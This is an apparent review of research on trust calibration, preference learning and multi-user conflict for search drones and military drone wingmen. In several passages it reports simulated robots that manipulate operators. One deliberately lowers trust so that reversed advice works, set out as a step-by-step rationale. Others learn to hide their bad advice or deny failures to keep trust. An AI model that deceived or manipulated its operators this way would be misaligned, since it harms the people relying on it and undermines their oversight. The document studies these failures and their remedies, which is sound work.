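If there really was no gain, it was probably because people didn't need the advice. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which presents results from the same 24 people, points out that participants could see the threat level and the search times themselves. They made similar choices whichever version they had. Only the adaptive learner matched those choices, so more of its recommendations were counted as followed, even though people may not have changed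 what they did. The number of recommendations followed therefore overstates reliance.

The same work simulated how trust changes when a person and a robot have different weights. People lost trust mainly when threats were common, and trust stayed fairly high when threats were rare. Even when the weights matched exactly, an extremely cautious person ended up with little trust in the robot. The robot chose the action with the best expected result, but the person judged it by what happened, and using the armoured robot usually turned out to have wasted time. A drone that shares its operator's caution could lose trust in the same way on a day when nothing goes wrong.

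### When low trust makes bad advice pay

The software in these experiments predicted how much each person trusted it, and a machine can misuse that prediction. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that advises someone whether to put on protective gear at each of 15 sites. The gear prevents injury but takes time to put on. The robot tracks the person's trust with the Beta model and chooses its advice to maximise the task reward, which counts only health and time.

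The result depends on what the simulated person does when they reject the advice. In the "disuse" model they use their own judgement, and in the "reverse psychology" model they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Under reverse psychology, the robot's reasoning goes like this:

1. A site looks safe, so the best outcome is for the person to go in without the gear.
2. The person's counts are 3 and 7, so their trust is 0.30. The model predicts a 30% chance that they follow the advice and a 70% chance that they do the opposite.
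3. If the robot honestly advises against the gear, the person goes in without it 30% of the time. If the robot recommends the gear, they go in without it 70% of the time.
4. Nothing in the task reward penalises bad advice, so the robot recommends the gear.
5. The site turns out to be safe, and the person counts the advice as a failure. With weights of 1 and 2, the counts become 3 and 9 and trust falls to 0.25. Opposite advice will now work 75% of the time.

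Very low trust is therefore about as useful to this robot as very high trust. It is also quicker to reach, because failures lower trust more than successes raise it. When trust was near the midpoint, the robot's best policy was to lower it deliberately. Under the disuse model, lowering trust had no benefit, because a person who ignored the robot would rely on their own, less accurate estimate of the danger.

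As a remedy, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking term to the reward:

reward at site *k* = task reward + bonus(*k*), if the advice raises trust

The bonus shrank as the mission went on, from about 30 points at the first site to 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last, where the robot still gave reversed advice. For comparison, the penalty for an injury was 110 points. In this simulation, trust rose only when the advice matched the actual danger, so the bonus in effect rewarded correct advice.

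The table shows average scores from 10,000 simulated missions in which the robot was accurate, trust started low at 0.33, and the robot assumed reverse psychology. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot's reward | Person does the opposite | Person uses own judgement | Final trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Task and trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |

Honesty lowered the team's score by 65 points when the robot was right about the person, while the bonus raised it by 46 points when the robot was wrong. When trust started high, at 0.67, the bonus made almost no difference to performance.

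An accurate model of the person worked better than the bonus. When people used their own judgement, a robot that expected them to scored −711 without any bonus. Bhat and colleagues likewise report that a version of the disuse model removes the manipulation, provided the robot and the person have the same values.

These simulations involved no real people, and Guo and colleagues support the reverse-psychology model only with research on how people treat each other. The later threat-search experiment gives some reason to doubt the model. With the non-learner and no good prior, average trust was 0.42, so under the model people would have followed about 17 of the 40 recommendations, but they followed 28. This check is rough because it treats a trust rating as a probability, but the result fits people who fall back on their own judgement much better than people who do the opposite of what is recommended.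 The simulation is still a useful warning, because a machine could learn a wrong model of its operator and act on it.

### Limiting the cost of seeking trust

It's hard to know how large a trust bonus should be. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, found a way to choose it so that the team can lose only a limited amount of task reward. The designer gives every state of trust a score, Φ. At each step the robot receives

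bonus = γ × Φ(new trust) − Φ(old trust)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up the discounted bonuses over a mission, the middle terms cancel and leave only the scores at the start and the end. The designer can therefore limit the total by limiting how much Φ varies between the possible end states. Guo and colleagues prove that if it varies by no more than ε/γ^N over a mission of N steps, the robot gives up at most ε of expected task reward.

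They tested this in another simulation, in which people do the opposite of what the robot recommends when their trust is low. With ε = 0, the robot reversed its advice whenever trust fell below the midpoint. With ε = 30, it also gave honest advice at some levels below the midpoint, and with ε = 300 it did so at most levels.

The method can also steer trust towards a target instead of always upwards. If the designer set the target to the drone's measured reliability, the bonus would reward well-calibrated trust. This seems a much better aim, but the researchers describe it without simulating it.

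A trust bonus can also teach a robot to hide its bad advice. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated the card game Cheat, in which players lie about the cards they put down. A robot knew whether the opponent had lied and advised its teammate whether to challenge. When trained only on the team's results, the robot used reverse psychology successfully 3,484 times when the opponent was cheating and 454 times when they were not. With an added trust bonus that applied when trust was low, the first count fell to 192 and the second rose to 1,468.

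A distrustful teammate discovers that reversed advice was wrong only if the opponent is cheating, because the teammate then challenges and the cards are revealed. If the opponent is honest, the teammate doesn't challenge and the cards stay face down. The bonus penalised only the bad advice that came to light. It also reduced the share of correct decisions at low trust from 73% to 42%, below the 53% achieved with random advice. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance between trust and performance. It would be a poor balance for a drone operator, who needs to know when the drone's advice is wrong and would find out less often.

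A robot can model people's trust without manipulating them. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), 20 people supervised a robot as it collected objects. When the robot considered their trust in deciding when to ask for help, it collected more objects on its own, people interrupted it less, and its median score was 84, compared with 69 when it did not consider trust.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied a case in which an automated car benefits from influencing human drivers, because they stop letting it merge if they learn that it always gives way. Earlier controllers prevented this by behaving unpredictably. BAIT instead balances influence over the driver against predictability, using a weight the designer sets. In a study with human drivers, it performed about as well as the unpredictable controllers, and drivers trusted it significantly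 more. But BAIT was designed to get drivers to yield, so their higher trust doesn't show that it acted in their interest.

### Earned trust or flattery?

There is a good case that a machine earns trust by adopting its operator's preferences. Sensor readings can't settle how much crash risk to accept for another hectare, so a drone does its job better when it uses the operator's answer. This fits Lee and See's definition, in which trust concerns the goals of the person who trusts. They also say trust rests on how well the machine performs, how it works, and its "purpose", which includes whether its aims match the person's.

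An experiment in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) supports this view. Robots with an incorrect model of their partner's attitude to risk completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with real people. People also rated these robots as less trustworthy, and trusted them less over time. Their distrust was sensible in this case because the robots were making the team perform worse.

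The argument that adapting to the operator is a form of flattery starts with the second threat-search experiment. The adaptive learner nearly doubled trust at the end of the mission and made people feel they were performing better, but their measured performance did not improve significantly. A machine that told people what they wanted to hear would produce the same pattern. Bhat, Shi and colleagues also judged performance by each participant's own preferences, so a reckless participant with a reckless adviser could still get a high score.

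Neither argument settles the matter, because the experiment did not measure trust in the software's priorities separately from trust in its competence. If people trusted the adaptive learner more only when it chose between speed and safety, their trust was well placed. But agreeing with its choices may also have made them less likely to question the reported threat levels, even though the drone that scanned for threats was equally accurate in all three conditions. This second possibility is more dangerous for a search drone, because an operator who likes the way it flies might stop double-checking its images.

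Other studies show that trust can depend on factors unrelated to merit. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), denying a failure was the most effective way for a robot to avoid losing trust. But pleasing people does not always earn their trust. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people enjoyed a robot that teased them by pretending to hand something over more than one that simply handed it over. They rated the teasing robot as slightly more competent, but much less reliable and less ethical. How much an operator likes a drone is therefore a poor substitute for measuring either their trust or the drone's results.

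A sensible compromise is to let the drone adopt the operator's preferences about acceptable options while regularly giving the operator evidence of how well it sees and flies. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue for aiming at enough trust for the task rather than as much as possible. If a robot's abilities are poorly suited to the task, the system should lower the operator's trust or give them more control. They also doubt that robots in high-risk work can be left to align themselves with human values. A robot that has to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian leave should pass the decision to a person. They have not tested the proposed framework as a whole.

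### How to tell calibrated trust from higher trust

Average trust scores can't show whether trust is well placed. In the CSIRO study, learned alerts led to useful help more often than threshold alerts, with no significant change in trust. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), simulated people had their highest average trust, 73 out of 100, in a robot that succeeded at only 33% of its tasks. That result may reflect the rules of the simulation more than human behaviour, but the mismatch could be detected only because the study also measured the gap between trust and performance.

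An experiment with real operators should therefore use machines that differ in reliability. Suppose one drone's reports are right 90% of the time and another's 60%, and operators at first expect both to be right 60% of the time. After the drones adapt to them, the average expectation rises to 75%. If operators now expect 90% from the first drone and 60% from the second, their trust is perfectly calibrated. The average would also be 75% if they expected 75% from both, but they would then undertrust the first drone and overtrust the second.

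For this comparison, the researchers have to ask operators both how much they trust the drone and how often they expect it to be right. Guo and Yang's participants answered both questions after every trial. The researchers also need a standard for whether the drone was right that doesn't depend on its agreeing with the operator, such as whether the orange patch was a jacket.

Researchers should measure reliance separately. The operator should make a provisional choice before seeing the advice and a final one afterwards, so that researchers can count how often good advice corrected a mistake and how often bad advice caused one. If 30 of 40 recommendations are good, an operator who accepts all 40 agrees with the machine more often than one who accepts only the good 30, but relies on it less wisely.

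To test for flattery, the experiment should vary the drone's preferences and its competence independently. Some operators would get a drone that shares their attitude to risk, and others would get one that does not. Within each group, half the drones would have a good image detector and half a poor one. Operators should rate their trust in the drone's choice of route separately from their trust in its detector. If a shared attitude to risk also raises trust in the detector, that extra trust is undeserved.

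The detector should also get worse partway through, as it would in fog. Operators with well-placed trust would start checking more images while still letting the drone choose its route. If operators whose drone flies the way they prefer are slower to start checking, the adaptation has made them overtrust the detector.

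## What should the machine do when teammates want different things?

In the examples so far, the drone has had only one operator to satisfy. A real search involves several people, who will not always agree on how the drone should fly. Suppose the team consists of the drone's operator, the leader of the ground search party and the rescue helicopter's pilot. When two of them give the drone conflicting answers, the right response depends on why they disagree.

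| Cause of disagreement | Example | What the drone should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | The operator chooses the low route, then the high one when the same question comes up again | Ask again, or average several answers |
| Unequal expertise | The leader has never flown a drone and misjudges how close the branches are | Give more weight to the better judge |
| Different information | The leader has heard a whistle from the north bank, and the operator has not | Pass on the information, then ask again |
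| Different goals | The pilot wants the valley clear for the helicopter, and the operator wants the drone to search it | Apply a rule that someone with authority has chosen |

Averaging teammates' answers works when they differ because of random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. It works badly when one teammate knows something another doesn't, as with the whistle. The leader would send the drone to the north bank and the operator would send it to the south. A compromise along the middle of the river would suit neither, though they would probably agree at once if the operator knew about the whistle. When teammates have different goals, collecting more answers only confirms that they disagree.

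When teammates differ in expertise, the machine should give their votes different weights. Suppose one teammate can tell which of two routes is safer 90% of the time, and the other two can do so 60% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the team would do better to follow the expert alone. The best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the person is right, which gives the expert 2.2 and the others 0.4 each. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), software uses error rates supplied in advance to choose whom to ask next. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) also accounts for the burden of asking each person, which matters when the best judge of altitude is busy checking images. But being better at estimating a risk does not entitle someone to more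 say in how much risk the team should accept.

The drone can narrow down why teammates disagree. If a person changes their answer when the drone repeats a question, the problem is probably noise. If the disagreement ends once everyone has the same information, it came from differences in what they knew. If the disagreement persists after both checks, it is more likely to be about goals.

To pass on the right information, the drone has to keep track of who knows what, and current AI models are not very good at this. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them control a household robot among simulated residents. The best models from six developers passed 87% of the tasks that required remembering a resident's preferences or history, but 66% of those that required working out what a resident knew or believed.

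### The average or the worst-off person?

Suppose the three teammates really do have different goals. The drone can either search the whole valley, which keeps the helicopter on the ground (plan X), or leave part of the valley to the helicopter (plan Y). The numbers are utilities, which measure how good each plan is for each person.

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 10 | 6 |
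| Search leader | 10 | 6 |
| Helicopter pilot | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 6.7 | 6 |
| Worst-off person | 0 | 6 |

X has the higher average, but a rule based only on the worst-off person selects Y. X also wins a majority vote, and would still win if Y were worth 600 to the pilot, because a vote doesn't record how strongly anyone feels.

Both rules compare one person's utilities with another's. The average compares gains and losses, and treats a point lost by the operator as equal to a point gained by the pilot. If we double the pilot's numbers to 0 and 12, the average favours Y by 8 to 6.7. The worst-off rule compares levels of utility. If we instead add 7 to the pilot's original numbers, making them 7 and 13, the lowest utility is 7 under X and 6 under Y, so the worst-off rule switches to X.

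We can't tell from the pilot's choices which of these scales is correct. Adding 7 to both numbers leaves the gap between the plans unchanged, and we can't separate strong preferences from consistent choices using comparisons. Someone therefore has to decide how to make teammates' scales comparable. A designer could set everyone's best plan to 1 and worst to 0, which assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. With only two plans, adding up these scores is the same as taking a majority vote.

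The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for averaging in 1955. As Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, he proved that a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group follows the standard axioms for rational choice under risk and is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

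Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse a compromise that maximises the weighted sum but guarantees everyone a minimum. Suppose the pilot must get at least 3. The drone could follow X on half of its flights and Y on the other half, which gives the pilot an average of 3 and the team an average of 6.3. The researchers prove that setting a minimum is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Here the pilot's weight would have to rise by a third, which would make the two plans score the same.

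The researchers tested the idea on 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. When they maximised average utility, some people ended up worse off than if the chatbot had picked answers at random. A guaranteed minimum protected these people, but the average fell as the minimum rose, because protecting a small number of people made the results worse for others. The researchers estimated the utilities from people's choices, so these results depend on the same assumption about scales.

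### What pooling everyone's answers does

When designers pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward function to them, they apply a rule for resolving disagreements, even if they never openly chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, on average. They call the rater's identity "hidden context", meaning information that affects the answers but that the software doesn't receive. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of options.

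Suppose the drone has two more possible plans, V and W. The operator and the leader rank the plans X, Y, V, W, from best to worst. The pilot ranks them Y, V, W, X.

| Plan | Share who prefer it to X | to Y | to V | to W | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | – | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Y | 33% | – | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| V | 33% | 0% | – | 100% | 44% |
| W | 33% | 0% | 0% | – | 11% |

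Two of the three people prefer X to every other plan, yet Y gets the highest reward. If the questions had compared only X and Y, X would have won. The drone's behaviour therefore depends on which poor plans the questions include. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, the Borda count can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the operator pretends that Y is the worst plan, Y's score falls to 56% and X wins.

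Pooling does no harm when people disagree only because of noise, as the raters in Pref-GUIDE mostly did. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility.

When teammates have different goals, a reward function learned from their pooled preferences can ignore a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so it learns to leave them out, even though a few users badly need the information. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many comparisons there are.

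In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad this can get by dividing the best possible average utility by the average that a method achieves. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person answers one comparison, this ratio is at least about β/2 in the worst case for any method. With a β of 10, the method might achieve only a fifth of the best possible average. For large β, the worst case for ordinary pooling is at least twice as bad. More consistent raters (higher β) make the problem worse because someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how much they prefer it.

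A team of three can avoid much of the trouble by recording who gave each answer and learning a separate reward function for each person. The team still has to compare its members' utilities, but it can see who disagrees and about what.

Even if nobody recorded who made each choice, software can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Their model explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when they mixed the two. A designer would be able to take a drop like this as a warning that one reward function is being used in place of several.

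### Weighting people by how much they agree

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), a method from the US Army Research Laboratory, uses raters' identities to estimate how reliable each person is without access to any right answers.

The method works because accurate people tend to agree with each other. Take the three teammates with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, and suppose each option is equally likely to be the better one. The expert and either of the others agree on 58% of questions and disagree on 42%, a difference of 0.16. The two weaker judges agree on 52% and disagree on 48%, a difference of 0.04. These differences are the covariances between people's answers, and software can calculate them from the answers alone.

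1. Everyone compares the same pairs of behaviours. The software records +1 if a person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second.
2. It calculates the covariance between each pair of people and arranges the results in a matrix.
3. It finds the matrix's leading eigenvector. This is a list with one weight per person that captures the main pattern of agreement. In the example, the expert gets the largest weight.
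4. For each comparison, it multiplies each person's answer by their weight and adds up the results. A positive total means that the crowd prefers the first behaviour.
5. It fits a reward function to these combined answers with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Chhan and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 people. Most of the simulated people made mistakes on 15% to 40% of comparisons, roughly the range an earlier study found in real people. The weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by 0 to 4 percentage points. It helped most when some people were much more reliable than others, and it was nearly always more accurate than the best individual.

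Small differences in accuracy can add up during training. In a crowd of 15, the weighted vote was about 4 points more accurate, and simulated robots trained on it learned to walk or run better in all three tasks. The advantage was much smaller with a crowd where the two votes were about equally accurate.

In another experiment, the simulated people had different goals. Eleven wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups at about zero. When Chhan and colleagues repeated this with groups of 110 and 40, the software found both groups without being given the number of groups. It could then work out each group's preferences with an error of 1% or less.

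Later in training, the split disappeared. The robot had learned to move fast and jump high at once, so a hop that was better for one group was usually better for the other. A conflict therefore depends on what the machine can do as well as on what people want. If a better camera lets the drone search from higher up, the operator and the pilot may stop disagreeing about altitude. But people who agree today may still have different goals, so the conflict can return, for example when the battery runs low.

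The early result also shows the danger of using the combined vote without checking for groups. A weight below zero means that the vote counts a person's answers in reverse. This makes sense for someone who is reliably wrong, but the four who wanted height were not wrong, and the vote would train the robot partly against their wishes. Chhan and colleagues assume that most of the crowd shares a goal, and they leave open how to balance the groups once the software has found them.

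The people in these experiments were all simulated, and each had to answer every question. This is a heavy demand on a search team, because every comparison takes up everyone's time. A team of three also has only three pairs of people from which to estimate reliability, so the method is better suited to preparing a good prior from many trainees than to settling an argument during a search.

### Weighing reasons instead of votes

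A machine can also ask people for their reasons. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) designed such a system for a robot that tests older people for frailty. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it for an accurate result, while the person being tested may be tired or in a hurry.

Before the session, both people choose the arguments they agree with from a list that the researchers drew up with healthcare staff and patients. Each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1, and it can support or attack an option or another argument. The robot adds up the strengths of an option's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get a total, E. It then adjusts the option's own starting score, s:

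strength = s + (1 − s) × E² / (1 + E²), if E is above 0

strength = s − s × E² / (1 + E²), if E is 0 or below

Suppose every starting score is 0.5. The caregiver gives two reasons to repeat the test, and the patient gives one reason not to. For repeating, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.60. Not repeating has a strength of 0.40, so the robot decides to repeat the test. Then the patient loses their balance. This supports another argument, that the patient might fall, and raises that argument's strength to 0.60. E for repeating falls to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 and not repeating has 0.505, so the robot decides against repeating the test.

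This approach suits cases where teammates disagree because they have different information, since adding a new fact as an argument can change the decision immediately. People can also inspect the reasons for the decision, although the robot does not yet explain them.

Civit and colleagues evaluated the system by calculating its decision for every combination of arguments; no patients or caregivers tried it. When the caregiver wanted to repeat the test and the patient did not, there were 262,144 combinations. The robot decided against repeating in 83% of them, in favour in 13%, and found a tie in the rest. With the arguments about falling removed, the figures were 50%, 39% and 11%. The robot is therefore more cautious when the arguments include a risk of falling. These percentages don't measure how often it would make a good decision, because real conversations don't produce every combination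 equally often.

The formula also favours people who are good at listing reasons, because two ordinary reasons scoring 0.5 each outweigh one urgent reason scoring 0.9. An argument that affects an option only through another argument counts for very little, so the outcome depends on how the designer connects the arguments. Civit and colleagues warn that giving experts' arguments higher scores could favour caregivers at the expense of patients' right to decide for themselves. The formula treats the risk of falling as an ordinary argument too, so enough opposing arguments can outweigh it. When the caregiver wanted a repeat of the test, the robot chose a repeat in 12% of the combinations where it had detected that risk. If nobody should repeat a test after nearly falling, the designer needs to set that as a fixed limit.

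### Rank, role and responsibility

In a real team, only some people have the authority to decide. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) treats human authority to override the robot or shut it down as essential for meeting legal and ethical requirements, and calls for a clear division of authority wherever people and robots share a function. The methods above have no natural way to represent such authority. If an incident commander disagrees with four subordinates who all agree with each other, Crowd-PrefRL may treat the commander as unreliable.

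Giving senior people larger weights only partly solves the problem. If the commander's vote counts three times, four subordinates can still outvote the commander, which should never happen in a chain of command. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which the software may weigh people's preferences but may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone senior.

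Whose preference takes priority should also depend on the subject. The commander may outrank the helicopter pilot but should not decide whether the helicopter can fly safely in the wind. Legal responsibility can lie with a third person. If a vote leads to a crash, the person who has to answer for it may have voted against the flight.

Language models can read a description of everyone's role, but evidence suggests they can't be relied on to work out who should prevail. Yang, Zhu and colleagues gave 26 models conflicting instructions from simulated users with different levels of authority, such as a chief executive who orders a project to stop and an engineer who wants to continue. Even leading models often failed to apply the order of priority consistently.

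The models that Kim and colleagues tested also did worst in the household designed around several people's competing interests. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of the tasks there, compared with 92% in the household of an older couple. Each task had only one appropriate outcome, which makes scoring easier but leaves out conflicts that have no agreed answer.

A model's own preferences can also affect how it handles a dispute. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) asked ten models to choose actions for a household robot in scenes where values such as safety, privacy and efficiency conflicted. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told them to prioritise a value that went against these tendencies, they chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. The scenes were artificial, but a commander would want to know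 that a drone can put privacy first when told to.

### Other ways to settle a conflict

The simplest rule is to obey the person in charge, which is fast and makes responsibility clear. But that person can be mistaken or lack information that someone else has. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that follows their orders literally. This advantage shrinks if the robot has a poor model of the person, so they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. If a commander seems to have confused east with west, the drone should point this out and wait for confirmation. Obedience also ignores what everyone else wants, so if the operator is in charge in the earlier example, the drone follows plan X and the pilot gets nothing.

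Dividing authority by subject protects more people. The leader could choose the area, the operator the altitude, and the pilot the times when the drone must stay out of the way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that people have no reason to misreport their preferences when a team settles each issue separately by a suitable vote, and letting one named person decide each issue is a special case of such a vote. Drawing lots for who decides also removes the incentive to lie, but it can badly hurt one person with a lot at stake when most of the others weakly prefer the opposite.

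The proof assumes that people's preferences on one issue don't depend on how the team settles the others. In a search they often do. The operator may choose a high altitude on the assumption that the drone will search open ground. If the leader then picks the woods, the drone will photograph only treetops, which neither of them wanted.

Asking the team can uncover missing information and better plans, but it interrupts several people at once. If each person's effort to answer counts as a loss of one hectare, asking all three is worthwhile only if the expected gain is more than three hectares. People may also go along with whoever outranks them, so their answers won't necessarily reveal what they want. The drone also needs something safe to do while it waits.

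The machine could instead take whichever option leaves the most choices open, for example by searching the ground that both plans include. This delays the choice between plans, but daylight and batteries run out, and keeping one person's options open can limit another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to give one user as much control as possible over what happened next. In small grid worlds, this reduced a bystander's control in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. One assistant stopped on the square that the bystander was trying to reach.

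Training the assistant to protect both people's control helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where the original version had done harm, and made no significant difference in the others. It also reduced how often the user reached their goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight but acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

For the search team, dividing authority by subject is probably the best starting point, with the person in charge deciding any question that involves more than one subject. Before take-off, the team should agree on this division, any minimum that each person needs, and what the drone should do while it waits for an answer. The drone can then learn each person's preferences separately and use them to spot conflicts early. If the pilot will need half of the valley at four o'clock, the drone can tell the operator at three and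 search that half first.

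## What has been tried with military operators?

A fighter pilot who directs drones has even less attention to spare than the search drone's operator, because the pilot is also flying an aircraft. Through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, the US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out a pilot's instructions. The Air Force has not publicly described any of these jets learning an individual pilot's preferences. Most related research has used civilians, simulations or both.

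### Drone wingmen in late 2026

In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger drone over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The MQ-20 was a stand-in for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled a CCA prototype for the first time. D'Urso (2026) quotes the Air Force's statement that the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A" in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The drone's software then chose and flew the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. In November, Stassis (2026) reported the first formation flight by several of these drones in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

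Two designs are in production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

It is unclear how many drones each pilot will direct. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that past proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. The October flight had one drone. By the fan-out formula, a pilot who needs ten seconds per drone could handle eight only if each could fly unattended for 70 seconds, and the pilot would then have no time to fly the fighter.

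On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in general. Trevithick quotes him as saying that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. Cropsey wants the pilot's remaining decisions to be simple and intuitive. His views carry some weight because he knows the programme, but they are not measurements of workload. The control device may be part of the problem, since TWZ has reported growing evidence that tablets add to a pilot's burden.

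### Plays, settings and overnight fixes

At a February 2026 panel, published by the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) as *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Air Force officers explained how pilots direct the drones. Each drone has two layers of software. The first, flight autonomy, keeps the aircraft flying safely and handles its basic functions. The second, mission autonomy, does the pilot's job, including staying in assigned airspace, avoiding other aircraft and choosing tactics. Engineers can update or replace the second layer without touching the first, and on one test flight they switched from one company's mission software to another's in mid-air. A preference learner would fit well in the second layer because nothing it learned could alter the flight software. The rules for avoiding other aircraft are also in the second layer, however, so they would need separate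 protection.

Pilots mostly direct the drones with "plays", as the commanders did in DARPA's swarm trial. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the acquisition programme, said that when pilots first tried the interface, they wanted to see all the information and control every detail. After watching the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it broader instructions. So the pilots, rather than the software, adapted. Helfrich took this as a sign of growing trust, but it could also mean that the pilots were too busy to keep checking, since he said the change was most noticeable during demanding tasks.

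The other choices come before take-off. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the aircraft. He said mission planning has to give the drones a set of requirements and constraints, and that without it they will fail. These can include a pilot's preferences, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, but somebody has to state those preferences explicitly, which reward learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

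Pilots can also change the software's behaviour by complaining about it. Jensen's "dream" is that a pilot who dislikes how the drone did something can say so after landing and find a corrected version loaded the next morning, though he conceded that this might be some way off. This would be a slow form of preference learning, with engineers in place of a reward model, and every pilot flying with that software would get the same changes.

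The Air Force has tied payment to this feedback. It buys the mission software separately from the aircraft, from a pool of six companies, and pays a company's full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs. Payment also depends on combat performance, which is important because a company paid only for pilots' approval would have reason to build software that pilots like, whether or not it performs well in combat. The feedback will at least come from operators. In one recent exercise, according to the U.S. Air Force, Jensen's unit ran every flight with its own airmen instead of engineers and test pilots.

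After a training flight, fighter pilots hold a debrief in which they question each other about mistakes until they find the cause. Jensen wants to do the same with the drones, using a large language model to explain what the software did and why. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that this capability is still in development. If it works, it could help distinguish pilots' preferences from their other reasons for overriding a drone. A pilot could learn whether the drone had misread its sensors, a fault for engineers to fix, or had read the situation correctly and chosen a tactic the pilot dislikes. The explanation would have to come from records of the software's decisions, because a language model can easily produce a plausible reason unrelated to why the software acted as it did.

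### A surveillance operator and an automated pilot

Better experimental evidence comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology, though not from military personnel. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 people, with an average age of 23, in a simulated aircraft cabin. Each played an intelligence analyst who had to identify ships along a coastline while software flew the aircraft. Some ships were armed, and the aircraft took damage if it flew within range of their weapons.

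A companion paper, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, describes four versions of the automated pilot.

| Version | What the automated pilot does | What the operator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waypoint | Flies a fixed search pattern | Send the aircraft somewhere else at any time |
| Collaborative | Flies a fixed search pattern | Request a new destination, which the software may refuse |
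| Collision avoidance | Flies the pattern but steers around armed ships | Choose a destination, which the aircraft reaches by a safe route |
| Search optimisation | Suggests a better search pattern | Accept it, reject it or ask for another |

Everyone flew each version twice, once with 10 slow ships and once with 20 ships moving three times as fast. The researchers varied the order to limit the effects of practice and fatigue.

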